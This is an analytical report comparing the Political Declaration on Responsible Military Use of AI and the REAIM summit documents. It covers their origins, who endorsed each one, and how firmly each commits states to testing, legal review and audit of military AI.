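# Testing, legal review and audit commitments for military AI: the Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

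## The Declaration and the REAIM summits: origins and endorsers

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (the Declaration) is a two-page statement of good practice for armed forces that use AI. The United States launched it in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits on the same subject that the Netherlands and South Korea began, also in February 2023. Each summit so far has ended with a document for governments to endorse: the Call to Action in The Hague (2023), the Blueprint for Action in Seoul (2024) and the Pathways to Action in A Coruña, Spain (2026). Lawyers call all four texts soft law, meaning written commitments between states that are not legally binding. This report focuses on the commitments about testing military AI, checking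 that its use is lawful and keeping it open to audit.

### From The Hague to Nairobi

The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits came out of an older, narrower debate about autonomous weapons. In 2016 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which now number 128, set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), deals with weapons that can identify, select and engage a target by themselves. It leaves out much of what armed forces do with AI, such as sorting intelligence or planning supplies.

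The first REAIM summit resulted from a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The summit's outcome was legally much weaker than a treaty, but it covered every military use of AI. The Netherlands and South Korea wanted to extend the discussion beyond autonomous weapons, according to a commentary from Singapore's RSIS, *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025). Expert meetings on autonomous weapons also motivated the American declaration, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023).

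The first summit took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised it, and South Korea co-hosted. According to the Dutch government, about 2,000 people attended from governments, companies, universities, think tanks and civil society. Government representatives agreed on the Call to Action. The summit also included workshops, an academic forum, a student hub and company product displays. The hosts did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. The hosts also announced a Global Commission of experts to work on definitions and on the conditions for governing military AI, which delivered its final report in September 2025.

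On the summit's second day, the US State Department unveiled the Declaration, an American proposal separate from the Call to Action. The United States hoped other governments would join it. The February version contained a provision on keeping AI out of the use of nuclear weapons, which the defence-technology news site DefenseScoop highlighted in its report. The revised Declaration has ten measures, lettered A to J, and none mentions nuclear weapons.

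The relaunch came in early November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit in Britain. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of endorsing states on 1 November. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, dates the revised text to 9 November in its entry *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023). On 13 November the U.S. State Department (2023) published a longer list of endorsers and promised expert exchanges and help with capacity-building. Washington convened the endorsers' first plenary meeting in March 2024. The United States paused its work on the Declaration after the change of administration in January 2025 (Harjani, 2026, *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*).

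South Korea's foreign and defence ministries ran the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Kenya and Singapore among the partners. Government representatives from more than 90 states joined a ministerial roundtable, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), and the programme for other participants had three plenary panels and 47 breakout sessions. Korean companies demonstrated military AI in a hotel lobby. This mix of diplomatic meeting and trade fair is one of the things that distinguishes REAIM from talks at the United Nations.

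The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the United Nations. They led General Assembly Resolution 79/239 in 2024, which resulted in a report by the Secretary-General, and Resolution 80/58 in 2025, which resulted in informal exchanges among states in Geneva in June 2026. Harjani, a researcher at the same Singapore school, argues that neither the report nor the exchanges have yet advanced specific areas of consensus, and that REAIM is still useful for technical matters, such as testing, that would not suit the General Assembly.

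Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026. It was originally planned for September 2025, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and Harjani blames the delay for a loss of momentum. Some observers expected A Coruña to be the last summit, but on 19 June 2026 Kenya announced a fourth, in Nairobi, for 7 and 8 April 2027. The dates have since moved to 14 and 15 April, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026). In the older talks, the 128 states in the GGE on LAWS reached consensus on a text in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

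### Who endorsed what

The official list of governments that endorsed the Call to Action at The Hague, dated 16 February, has 57 names, including Palestine (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). This count is more reliable than the press figures. *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (Sterling, 2023), a Reuters report, gave more than 60, and Dutch News gave 60. China and the United States are on the list, but Brazil, India, Israel, Russia and Ukraine are not, so accounts that count Russia among the endorsers are mistaken. Courthouse News reported that twenty other governments attended but had not signed by the close of the summit, for reasons that were unclear at the time.

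Counts of the Declaration's endorsers differ mainly because more states kept joining and because some reporters left out the United States. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) gives 32 states for 1 November, while news reports of 31 exclude the United States. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, worked on the Declaration's text, but Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, did not. According to Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support*, the State Department announced on 13 November that 45 foreign governments had joined, which makes 46 states with the United States. The following week, Vergun's Defense Department news story, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, put the total at 47. The total reached 51 by January 2024 and, according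 to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), 54 by the March plenary.

In Seoul, 61 states supported the Blueprint. Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that the United States supported it but China, which had endorsed the Call to Action, did not. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the Pathways to Action on 5 February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*. More governments endorsed it later, and the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names.

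| Document | Date of count | Endorsers | United States | China | Russia | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | 16 February 2023 | 57 | yes | yes | no | Government of the Netherlands |
| Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 32 | yes | no | no | Steene and Jenks |
| Declaration | late November 2023 | 47 | yes | no | no | Vergun |
| Declaration | 19 March 2024 | 54 | yes | no | no | Akin Gump |
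| Blueprint for Action | 10 September 2024 | 61 | yes | no | no | South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Pathways to Action | 5 February 2026 | 35 | no | no | no | The Straits Times |
| Pathways to Action | later in 2026 | 45 | no | no | no | Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |

The fall from 57 to 45 endorsers understates the turnover, since only 33 governments are on both the Dutch and Spanish lists. Twenty-four governments that endorsed the Call to Action are missing from the Pathways list, including the United States, China, Poland, the three Baltic states and every Arab endorser except Morocco. Twelve governments on the Spanish list had not endorsed in The Hague, including Ukraine, Pakistan, Kenya, Ghana, Senegal and the Philippines, so the group is not simply European. A government missing from the list did not necessarily refuse to endorse. Ten governments endorsed only after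 the summit, and others may never have followed up. Several people at the summit told Reuters that uncertainty about relations between Europe and the United States had made some governments wary of joint texts.

The Declaration's endorsers differed somewhat from those of the Call to Action. Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Kosovo, Liberia, Libya, Malawi and San Marino were on the State Department's list of 13 November 2023 but had not endorsed the Call to Action, while Norway, Poland and Switzerland had endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague but were not on the list. India, Israel, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine were also absent. Wang reported for the South China Morning Post that China had not endorsed the Declaration either, and in 2024 TheBlaze, an American news site relaying another outlet's report, said the same of Brazil. Several of the states with the most active military AI programmes,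 China, Russia, Israel and India, have never endorsed the Declaration. The United States has endorsed every one of these texts except the latest.

### What an endorsement commits a state to

A state that joins a treaty accepts legal duties, and other parties have a legal claim against it if it breaks them. Endorsing the Declaration or a REAIM document creates no such duty. Steene and Jenks state that the Declaration neither changes the endorsing states' existing obligations under international law nor adds new ones. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, describe the REAIM documents as unenforceable.

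Endorsing the Declaration is still a public promise to do specific things. Endorsing states pledge to implement the ten measures, make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures, and continue discussions with one another. They also promise to support other efforts at responsible use and to promote the measures to other states. A government that ignores these pledges can expect criticism and perhaps some loss of trust among allies, but no formal penalty. The text sets no deadline, creates no secretariat and contains no procedure for leaving. When the United States paused its work on the Declaration in 2025, the other endorsers had grounds to complain because it had pledged to continue discussions, but they had no legal claim.

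International humanitarian law, the body of rules for conduct in armed conflict, binds states whether or not they have endorsed soft law such as the Declaration. Steene and Jenks point out that the fundamental principles of humanitarian law are customary law for every state. An endorsing state that fields a targeting system without testing it breaks a political promise. If its forces then use the system to attack civilians unlawfully, the state is legally responsible, just as it would be if it had never endorsed the Declaration.

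The promise also covers much more than weapons. Steene and Jenks emphasize that the Declaration's term, "military AI capabilities", is not a euphemism for them. The term includes software that helps commanders make decisions, tools that combine intelligence data, and systems for payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion.

### The vocabulary of testing, legal review and audit

For software that marks armoured vehicles in drone video so that a human analyst can review them, the *well-defined use* is the task and the conditions for which its makers designed and tested it. Those conditions might be a particular camera and range of heights, daylight, open country, and an analyst checking every mark. Running the same software at night over a city would be a different use.

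*Testing* means running the software on footage where the right answers are known and counting the vehicles it misses and the tractors it marks by mistake. *Evaluation* means judging whether those results are good enough for the job. *Verification* means checking whether the software meets its written specification, for instance a requirement to find nine vehicles in ten. *Validation* means checking whether software that meets the specification suits its actual use. If the engineers wrote the specification around desert footage, the software might meet it perfectly and still be useless in snow. Specialists call the four together TEVV (testing, evaluation, validation and verification), though they draw the lines between them in slightly different places.

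TEVV contributes to *assurance*, the broader body of evidence and argument that a system is safe, secure and effective enough for a stated use. Assurance includes test scores, checks that an enemy cannot tamper with the system, records of faults in service, and a reason to think that last year's evidence still holds after a software update. On Steene and Jenks's reading, the worse the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous the testing and assurance should be, so payroll software needs less than a missile-defence system.

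Two armed forces may not mean the same thing when they call a system "tested". In *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024), Adam Hepworth, an Australian Army officer, argues that rigorous frameworks for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) will help build robust oversight. In the same publication, Harjani warns that different countries' militaries may end up with fragmented test practices, and thinks complete interoperability is unrealistic. The harder question for these commitments may therefore be which standard a state has tested to.

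*Legal review* is a state's own examination of whether it can lawfully use a weapon, or a means or method of warfare. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but reviews new weapons under its own policy. Article 36 plainly covers missiles but not payroll software. The vehicle-marking software is harder to classify because it harms nobody itself but may influence what a commander attacks.

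*Auditability* is whether specified people can inspect how a system was built, what data went into it, and what it did. For the vehicle software, that would mean access to the training footage, the design documents and a log of what it marked and when. In the Declaration, the auditors are the state's own "relevant defense personnel", whereas outside the armed forces an audit often suggests an independent examiner, such as the accountant who checks a company's books. Steene and Jenks add that the measure does not require states to let anyone outside their defence establishment inspect a system.

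## What the documents ask for on testing, legal review and audit

Testing appears in all four texts, legal review in three, and audit by name in two. The table compares the wording of the Call to Action from the first REAIM summit, the revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the Blueprint from the 2024 REAIM summit, and the Pathways from the REAIM summit in A Coruña.

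| | Call to Action (Feb 2023) | Declaration (Nov 2023) | Blueprint for Action (Sept 2024) | Pathways to Action (Feb 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Point 8: governments "recognise" that adopting AI without sufficient testing may cause inadvertent harm | H: systems should have "explicit, well-defined uses". I: states should ensure "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within those uses, over the whole life cycle | 10: "Commit to engaging in further discussions" on measures, among them test protocols | 15: "Promote" TEVV, write it into policy, doctrine and procurement, and tie each system to its tested use cases |
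| Legal review | No clause; only a general reference to international legal obligations | B: "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" | 11: "Encourage the development of effective legal review procedures" | 16: "Conduct legal reviews" of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare |
| Audit | No clause; point 10 covers data quality | F: development methods, data and documents should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" | 9(f): relevant personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" a system's outputs | 18: "Maintain audit trails and documentation", including incident reporting |

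The line introducing each list of clauses matters as much as the verbs in the list. In all three REAIM texts, governments "invite" a mixed audience of states, companies, universities and civil society to act. "Conduct legal reviews" in the Pathways is therefore an invitation, and only "as applicable". In the Declaration, the endorsing states say they "will" implement the measures. The 2023 Declaration therefore still contains the firmest promise overall, although the firmest clause on legal review dates from 2026.

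### The Declaration, measure by measure

All ten measures in the Declaration use the verb "should". In the Lieber Institute's *Nova 2, Legion-X, and the AI Political Declaration* (2023), Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, takes the use of "should" instead of "shall" as confirmation that the text is not a binding agreement. Six of the ten measures also contain "appropriate" or "appropriately", as do three of the six closing pledges. Steene and Jenks explain the word as a way to scale testing and safeguards to the consequences of a failure. That seems sensible, but each state decides for itself where on the scale a system belongs.

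The testing commitment depends on measure H, under which a state should define what a system is for and have it built for that purpose, and measure I, under which the state should test the system within that purpose. Steene and Jenks link the two because a vague purpose makes unintended results more likely and a clear one makes a system easier to test. For the software that marks armoured vehicles in drone video, the defence ministry would write down the intended conditions, and engineers would then test the software in them. Because measure I covers the entire life cycle, they would also have to test it after an update. For systems that keep learning in service, states should make sure, for instance by monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded.

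The text is less clear about what happens when a commander uses the software outside its defined use, such as for a night flight over a city. No measure expressly forbids this. Measure E (appropriate care) and measure G (training in a system's limitations) both bear on the decision, but neither requires new tests. On a stricter reading, the night flight is a new use, which the state should define and test like any other. The text supports both readings, and the choice between them matters a good deal for commercial models that no one built for a particular military task. Measure I also sets no error rate, refers to no technical standard and does not require testers to be independent of the builders.

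Measure B mentions legal review only as an example of the "appropriate steps" a state can take to keep its use of AI lawful. Steene and Jenks mention two others, training in the law of armed conflict and procedures for reporting violations of it. A state could therefore keep its promise under B without a legal review of every system. But B applies to all military AI capabilities, so it covers intelligence and planning software that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I may not. The measure's second sentence is weaker because states need only "consider" how to use AI to protect civilians. Steene and Jenks read this as protection beyond what the law already requires.

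Measure F, the audit clause, lists the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation used to develop a system, but not records of what the system did in service. An auditor working from F alone could inspect the footage used to train the vehicle software, but might find no log of the marks it made on a particular day.

Several other measures support these three. Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with "high-consequence applications", which the drafters did not define. Steene and Jenks note that C leaves out the use of such systems, which other measures cover. Their example of good practice is a US directive that, with some exceptions, requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Measure D concerns "unintended" bias. Steene and Jenks explain that bias can also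 be deliberate, since an army short of air-defence officers might build a preference for them into its promotion software. Measure G concerns automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking. This also matters for testing, because the vehicle software's safety depends partly on whether the analyst really checks each mark.

Under Measure J, states should have appropriate safeguards against system failures. For example, a system might be able to detect and avoid unintended effects, and its operators might be able to switch it off when it misbehaves. Steene and Jenks stress that an unintended consequence need not be unlawful. Their example of a safeguard is the automatic monitoring and self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react much faster than a person could.

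Nasu doubts that engineers can apply J as it stands, because it is hard to say what should trigger the safeguard. A time limit might expire after the weapon has degraded, or end a useful mission early. Deactivating a drone whenever its operators lose contact would remove one of its main advantages, which is that it can keep working when communications fail. "Unintended behavior", the trigger in J, has many possible causes, including enemy interference. Nasu suggests different thresholds for different functions. States could argue that even a slight loss of reliability should stop a grenade-carrying drone that has to tell fighters from civilians, whereas a small drone that maps the inside of buildings could navigate much worse without doing harm. Someone would still have to define such thresholds in measurable terms, which the Declaration does not do.

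Nasu also thinks measure J of the Declaration, on safeguards, could become legally binding, since it covers behaviour that existing law does not prohibit. Nasu suggests two routes. The first is that a state's public statements can bind it, as when the International Court of Justice held France to its statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. This comparison seems weak, because the court requires a clear intention to be bound and the United States presented the Declaration as non-binding from the start. The second is customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. That is more plausible, but many armed forces would first have to adopt similar safeguards.

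The six closing pledges, above all the pledge to implement the measures, turn the list of measures into a promise. Steene and Jenks similarly read measure A as showing that endorsement "entails work" inside the armed forces as well as political support. According to Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, 58 states had made this promise by November 2024.

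The pledge to release "appropriate information" sets no format or minimum content, so a government could publish a policy paper, keep every test result secret and still say it had complied. That makes compliance hard for outsiders to check. The states may also refine the measures or add new ones, so they could tighten the wording without starting again.

### From twelve points to ten

The February 2023 version of the Declaration was largely an American text. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in an international law journal, describes it as an international version of principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and NATO in 2021. By that October, the United States had announced no other endorsers. It negotiated the November version with the states that then joined. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes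 most of the changes to bargaining over individual words.

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists all twelve February points, which allows a direct comparison.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | "effective steps, such as legal reviews", so that states "only" use AI lawfully | "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews"; no "only"; a new sentence on protecting civilians |
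| Senior oversight | "all" systems with high-consequence applications | No "all"; officials should oversee "effectively and appropriately" |
| Principles | "adopt, publish, and implement" | "adopt and implement" |
| Care | "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "appropriate care" |
| Audit | "auditable" methods, data and documents, with no mention of the auditor | "transparent to and auditable by" the state's relevant defence personnel |
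| Testing | Rigorous testing; "a monitoring process" for systems that keep learning | Same testing sentence; states should ensure that safety features have not degraded, with monitoring as an example |
| Deactivation | States should design systems so that operators can deactivate them | Deactivation is an example of an appropriate safeguard |
| Exports | Discussions should include how to apply the practices to exports | No mention |
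| Nuclear weapons | Human control over actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |

The main sentence on testing and the clause on well-defined uses are identical in the February and November versions. The sentence on systems that keep learning arguably became firmer. A state could have satisfied the February wording with a monitoring process that missed a fault, but under the November wording it should make sure the safety features still work.

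Depp considers the new audit clause a sturdier commitment because it requires transparency for auditors as well as access. This is true, but the November text also rules out an argument that the February text allowed. The February text left open who the auditors might be, so a parliament or an ally could have argued that "auditable" included them.

The wording on legal review and deactivation became weaker between February and November. The steps states were to take on legal review changed from "effective", which can be judged by results, to "appropriate", which is largely a matter of the state's own judgment. The change to deactivation is bigger. Under the February text, states were to design all military AI so that they could switch it off if it misbehaved, but in November this became one possible safeguard among others. Vergun's story on the November text still listed the ability to detect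 and avoid unintended behaviour as something military AI systems should have, which is closer to the February wording. Nasu's argument that J could grow into a legal duty would have been stronger with the earlier text.

Depp considers every change apart from the loss of the nuclear clause either an improvement or very minor, which seems too generous given what happened to deactivation. The drafters moved the commitment to continued discussions from the twelve points to the closing pledges, rather than abandoning it as Depp writes. They did remove the sentence about exports. It was only a promise to discuss the subject, but it was the one place where the Declaration touched on what happens when a state sells its military AI to another.

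States no longer have to publish their principles, but they pledge to release information about how they implement the measures. MeriTalk's summary of the February commitments includes a public commitment to the practices but nothing about reporting on implementation. If states honour the new pledge, it should be more useful than the old one, because publishing a principle does little to show whether a state follows it.

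The preamble also changed. In the February text, as the website beSpacific quoted it, states should apply the measures "across the life cycle" of a system. In the November text, they should apply them "at relevant stages throughout the life cycle". The change makes little difference to testing, because measure I covers "entire life-cycles".

### The clause on nuclear weapons

Under the nuclear clause in the February version of the Declaration, humans were to stay in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues trace the wording to an earlier working paper, which France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted in 2022 to a review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

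Accounts of why it was removed differ slightly. According to Su and colleagues, American consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". Depp reports that many of the states joining the Declaration did not want to appear to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to limits on them. Both could be true, since the allies may have wanted to discuss that concern. Depp expected the omission to have little effect on American policy, because the United States had already committed to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

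The Blueprint of September 2024 repeated the clause in almost the same words but added "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This partly answers the objection Depp describes. The nuclear-armed states that endorsed the Blueprint were France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Su and colleagues point out that the Blueprint leaves open what "human control and involvement" means in practice. An officer who approves a computer's warning of an incoming attack without questioning it might satisfy the wording. The Pathways of 2026 do not mention nuclear weapons.

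The Declaration still covers nuclear forces even with the clause removed. Software that helps detect a missile launch is a military AI capability, so the measures on testing and audit apply to it. Su and colleagues expect any data audit in this field to take place within one state, or at most between close partners such as Britain and the United States, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts what nuclear-armed states can share.

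### The REAIM texts, 2023 to 2026

The Call to Action contains no commitment to test anything. In point 8, governments recognise that adopting AI too slowly may put them at a military disadvantage, and that adopting it too early, without enough research, testing and assurance, may cause inadvertent harm. The only action that follows is to exchange more lessons about reducing risk. Seven of the 25 points open with "We recognise". Some nearby statements are firmer, for example that data protection and data quality mechanisms "should be established", but the closest thing to a request for rules is point 19, in which governments invite states to develop national frameworks and principles.

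Paragraph 10 of the Blueprint commits states to "further discussions" on developing measures that include "rigorous testing and evaluation (T&E) protocols" and "comprehensive verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) processes". (Accreditation is an official decision that a system is acceptable for a particular purpose.) A government could therefore meet this commitment by sending a diplomat to a workshop on test protocols. Su and colleagues list continuous monitoring among the Blueprint's safety measures, but it too is only a subject for discussion. Its inclusion was still an advance, since they found nothing on monitoring or maintenance in the Call to Action, China's 2021 position paper on military AI or General Assembly Resolution 79/239.

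In paragraph 11 of the Blueprint, on legal review, states similarly encourage the development of review procedures, which is not the same as carrying out reviews. This may be because many endorsers would need to establish a procedure first. RSIS notes that only a few countries have the capacity to review new weapons, and that Additional Protocol I does not specify how to do it. RSIS also regretted that the Blueprint offered no guidance on implementation. The organizers seem to have recognized this gap. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the Blueprint a "declarative document", and the foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, spoke of the need to turn its principles into concrete actions.

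Paragraph 7 of the Pathways refers to a conviction that the time has come to take steps towards "operationalization" of the earlier texts, and most of the clauses that follow name something a defence ministry can do. The procurement clause in paragraph 15 may be the most practical. A ministry buying the vehicle-marking software could write the tests into the contract and refuse to accept the product until it passed. The same paragraph includes certification "where appropriate" and a link between each system and the use cases in which testers have validated it, which is close to measures H and I of the Declaration. However, the Pathways use only the verb "promote" for testing itself, whereas endorsers of the Declaration said that states should "ensure" it.

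Paragraph 16, on legal review, is the clearest gain. Unlike measure B, it does not offer training or reporting as alternatives. But it is narrower in scope, covering only weapons, means and methods of warfare, so planning software may fall outside it. Parties to Additional Protocol I already have this duty under Article 36, so the paragraph adds more for Pakistan and Turkey, which endorsed the Pathways but have not joined the Protocol. The phrase "consistent with applicable international legal obligations" still gives them some discretion. In paragraph 23(a), states also invite one another to share their legal review methods, voluntarily and where national security allows.

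Of the three areas, audit advanced furthest across the REAIM documents. The Call to Action contained nothing on it, and the Blueprint expressed a hope that personnel could trace a system's outputs. Paragraph 18 of the Pathways covers audit trails over the whole life cycle, with incident reports and lessons learned. These trails include the record of what a system did in service, which measure F leaves out. Paragraph 20 adds digital forensics and investigations after an operation, but only as things to "consider". Neither paragraph specifies who should be able to read the records.

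The Pathways are not firmer on every point. They contain no equivalent of measure J's deactivation safeguard, no call for senior officials to oversee high-consequence systems and no pledge to report publicly on implementation. In paragraph 14, risk assessments before deployment are only something to "consider". In paragraph 11, governments acknowledge that fast advances in AI, possibly including artificial general intelligence, may outpace the assurance methods on which the other paragraphs rely, but they set out no action in response. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds that the Pathways reflect the guiding principles of the Global Commission, the expert body that the first summit's hosts set up, but leave out three of its five core recommendations.

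The Pathways, the firmer text, also have fewer endorsers than the Blueprint, though the political tension around the A Coruña summit may explain that better than the wording does. Australia, Britain, Japan and Singapore endorsed both the Declaration and the Pathways. They promised in the Declaration to implement measures on testing and audit, and the Pathways give them more detail on how. Pakistan endorsed the Pathways but, according to Depp, had not signed the Declaration by March 2024. Unless it has joined since, it has accepted an invitation to conduct legal reviews and keep audit trails but has not made the Declaration's pledge to implement such measures.

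## The case for voluntary commitments

The people who wrote the Declaration and hosted the REAIM summits mostly defend them as a beginning. Steene and Jenks call the Declaration "an important first step, but still only a first step". In their foreword to *Responsible by Design* (2025), the final report of the Global Commission (GC REAIM), the Dutch foreign and defence ministers similarly credit the first summit with helping to start an international discussion, and describe the work since as turning awareness into practice. Much of the case for voluntary commitments therefore depends on what states do after endorsing them.

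### The Global Commission's report

Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the 18-member Commission. Its members included Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long campaigned against autonomous weapons. The Commission's central idea is "responsibility by design": legal and ethical requirements should shape a system from the earliest stage of development. For the software that marks armoured vehicles in drone video, a lawyer and a tester might help write the specification before engineers collect any footage.

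The third of the Commission's five core recommendations deals most directly with assurance. The Commission wants states to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility for AI systems and rest "demonstrably" on training and rigorous TEVV. These policies should also include legal evaluation, risk assessment, compliance monitoring and internationally agreed best practices. The word "demonstrably" makes the recommendation more demanding than measure I of the Declaration, because a state would need evidence it could show to others.

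The other recommendations are to base military AI on ethics and international law, to hold a permanent international dialogue, to create a network of experts, and to agree "at a legally binding level" that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Commission would also accept national policy declarations as a way to make the nuclear commitment, although such declarations do not normally bind anyone. It does not think soft law alone is enough. In its 2025 evidence to the UN Secretary-General, *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission called for both binding and non-binding instruments.

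### Speed

States can agree on a voluntary text quickly because no parliament has to ratify it, and they can revise it without amending a treaty. In its UN submission, the Commission credits soft law with "rapid, flexible responses to technological developments". This argument depends on AI changing faster than diplomats can write treaties, and on states using their freedom to revise.

The record supports the claim about speed. The United States took less than nine months to turn its own draft into a text with 32 endorsers. After more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons, states had agreed on core principles but were still discussing whether they needed new regulation at all, according to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook. The group's agreement in September 2026 reduced the contrast, and 76 states now support moving to treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer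 Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them are parties to the convention, a majority of its members, but the parties decide by consensus.

REAIM has produced three texts in three years, and they have become more specific about testing and audit. But the Declaration's wording has not changed since November 2023, despite the pledge to refine it. A government can also drop a voluntary commitment as easily as it took it on.

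### Scope

The voluntary texts also cover much more than autonomous weapons, the subject of the treaty talks. The Commission argues that most international initiatives have focused on either civilian AI or autonomous weapons and have neglected other military uses of AI. The broader scope matters if much of the danger comes from systems that do not fire weapons.

A treaty on weapons that select and engage targets by themselves would not cover a program that suggests targets for an officer to approve, because a person makes the decision. Yet the Commission finds repeated failures to comply with humanitarian law, particularly where AI assists targeting. These include misclassifying civilians and failing to assess proportionality, which means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. It also warns of "satisficing", when a commander accepts a recommendation without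 looking further. Tests of the software alone would not reveal that problem, so testers would have to watch officers using it under pressure.

The Commission also thinks binding regimes are difficult to design for general-purpose technologies, which is a reason to use soft law for the wider field of military AI even if states agree a treaty on autonomous weapons. Soft law and a treaty could support each other, but SIPRI warned in September 2025 that states might be missing an opportunity to align the discussions.

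Covering all military uses of AI makes the commitments vaguer, which is why so much depends on the word "appropriate". In its UN submission, the Commission proposed sorting military AI into operational uses, such as fighting and intelligence, and administrative uses, such as logistics and training, so that governments could decide which to deal with first. This seems sensible, and states might accept firmer wording for a shorter list of systems.

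### Armed forces and companies

Voluntary texts may also attract governments, armed forces and companies that would refuse a treaty. The American drafters tried to make the Declaration attractive to defence ministries. A US fact sheet quoted by Steene and Jenks lists the Declaration's goals, which include preserving states' right to self-defence and their ability to develop and use military AI. According to the fact sheet, AI could give decision-makers better information faster, which could help avoid unintended escalation. An army is probably more willing to accept testing rules from people who want its systems to work than from people who want to ban them.

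There is some evidence that this approach works. Pakistan and Turkey, which are not parties to Additional Protocol I, both endorsed the Pathways, which include a paragraph on legal reviews. The defence ministries of Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain also took part in the Commission's work by commenting on its draft report. However, all six countries have hosted or co-hosted a REAIM summit, so they were already supporters.

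The argument is weaker for the largest military powers, since the United States, China and Russia did not endorse the Pathways. It is also weak for companies, which attend the summits but do not endorse the texts. The list of organisations that commented on the Commission's draft includes NATO's venture capital fund but no arms manufacturer or AI developer.

The Commission is also less optimistic than the fact sheet about the benefits. It thinks AI might help locate civilians or deliver aid, but it finds little empirical evidence so far that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. If the benefits turn out to be small, armed forces will have less reason to see the testing commitments as in their own interest.

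### Sharing methods

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, recalled in *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission* (2025) that military AI was still a relatively new topic for many states in 2023, when these processes began. A defence ministry that has never tested an AI system could benefit from another country's test plan even if no treaty requires it to run the tests.

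Supporters of voluntary commitments emphasise meetings as much as texts. Steene and Jenks expected that, from early 2024, the Declaration's endorsers would share best practices and lessons learned. Before the Seoul summit, REAIM's organisers held regional workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and an online event for Europe and North America. Under the Commission's proposal, the expert network would maintain collections of trusted material and help states that lack expertise. Its members also discussed a committee or consortium that would recommend ways of testing AI systems, including generative AI.

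This argument assumes that experienced states will share their methods in useful detail. Harjani points out in the RSIS commentary on the Blueprint that countries have no incentive to open their military data sets to outside scrutiny. Test results are just as sensitive, since a full report on the vehicle-marking software would show an enemy which weather or camouflage defeats it. States are therefore more likely to share procedures than results. That could still help a good deal, because a ministry can copy another state's test plan without seeing its results.

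### From practice to law

Supporters also hope that shared practice will eventually become law. Nasu's argument about the Declaration's safeguards relied on public statements and customary law. The Commission describes another route, through due diligence duties that it believes states already have. These duties require states to try to prevent, stop or redress harm, and the effort required changes with the risks. The Commission concludes that states must adopt best practices and expert consensus as they emerge, and that they are already obliged to develop robust TEVV procedures.

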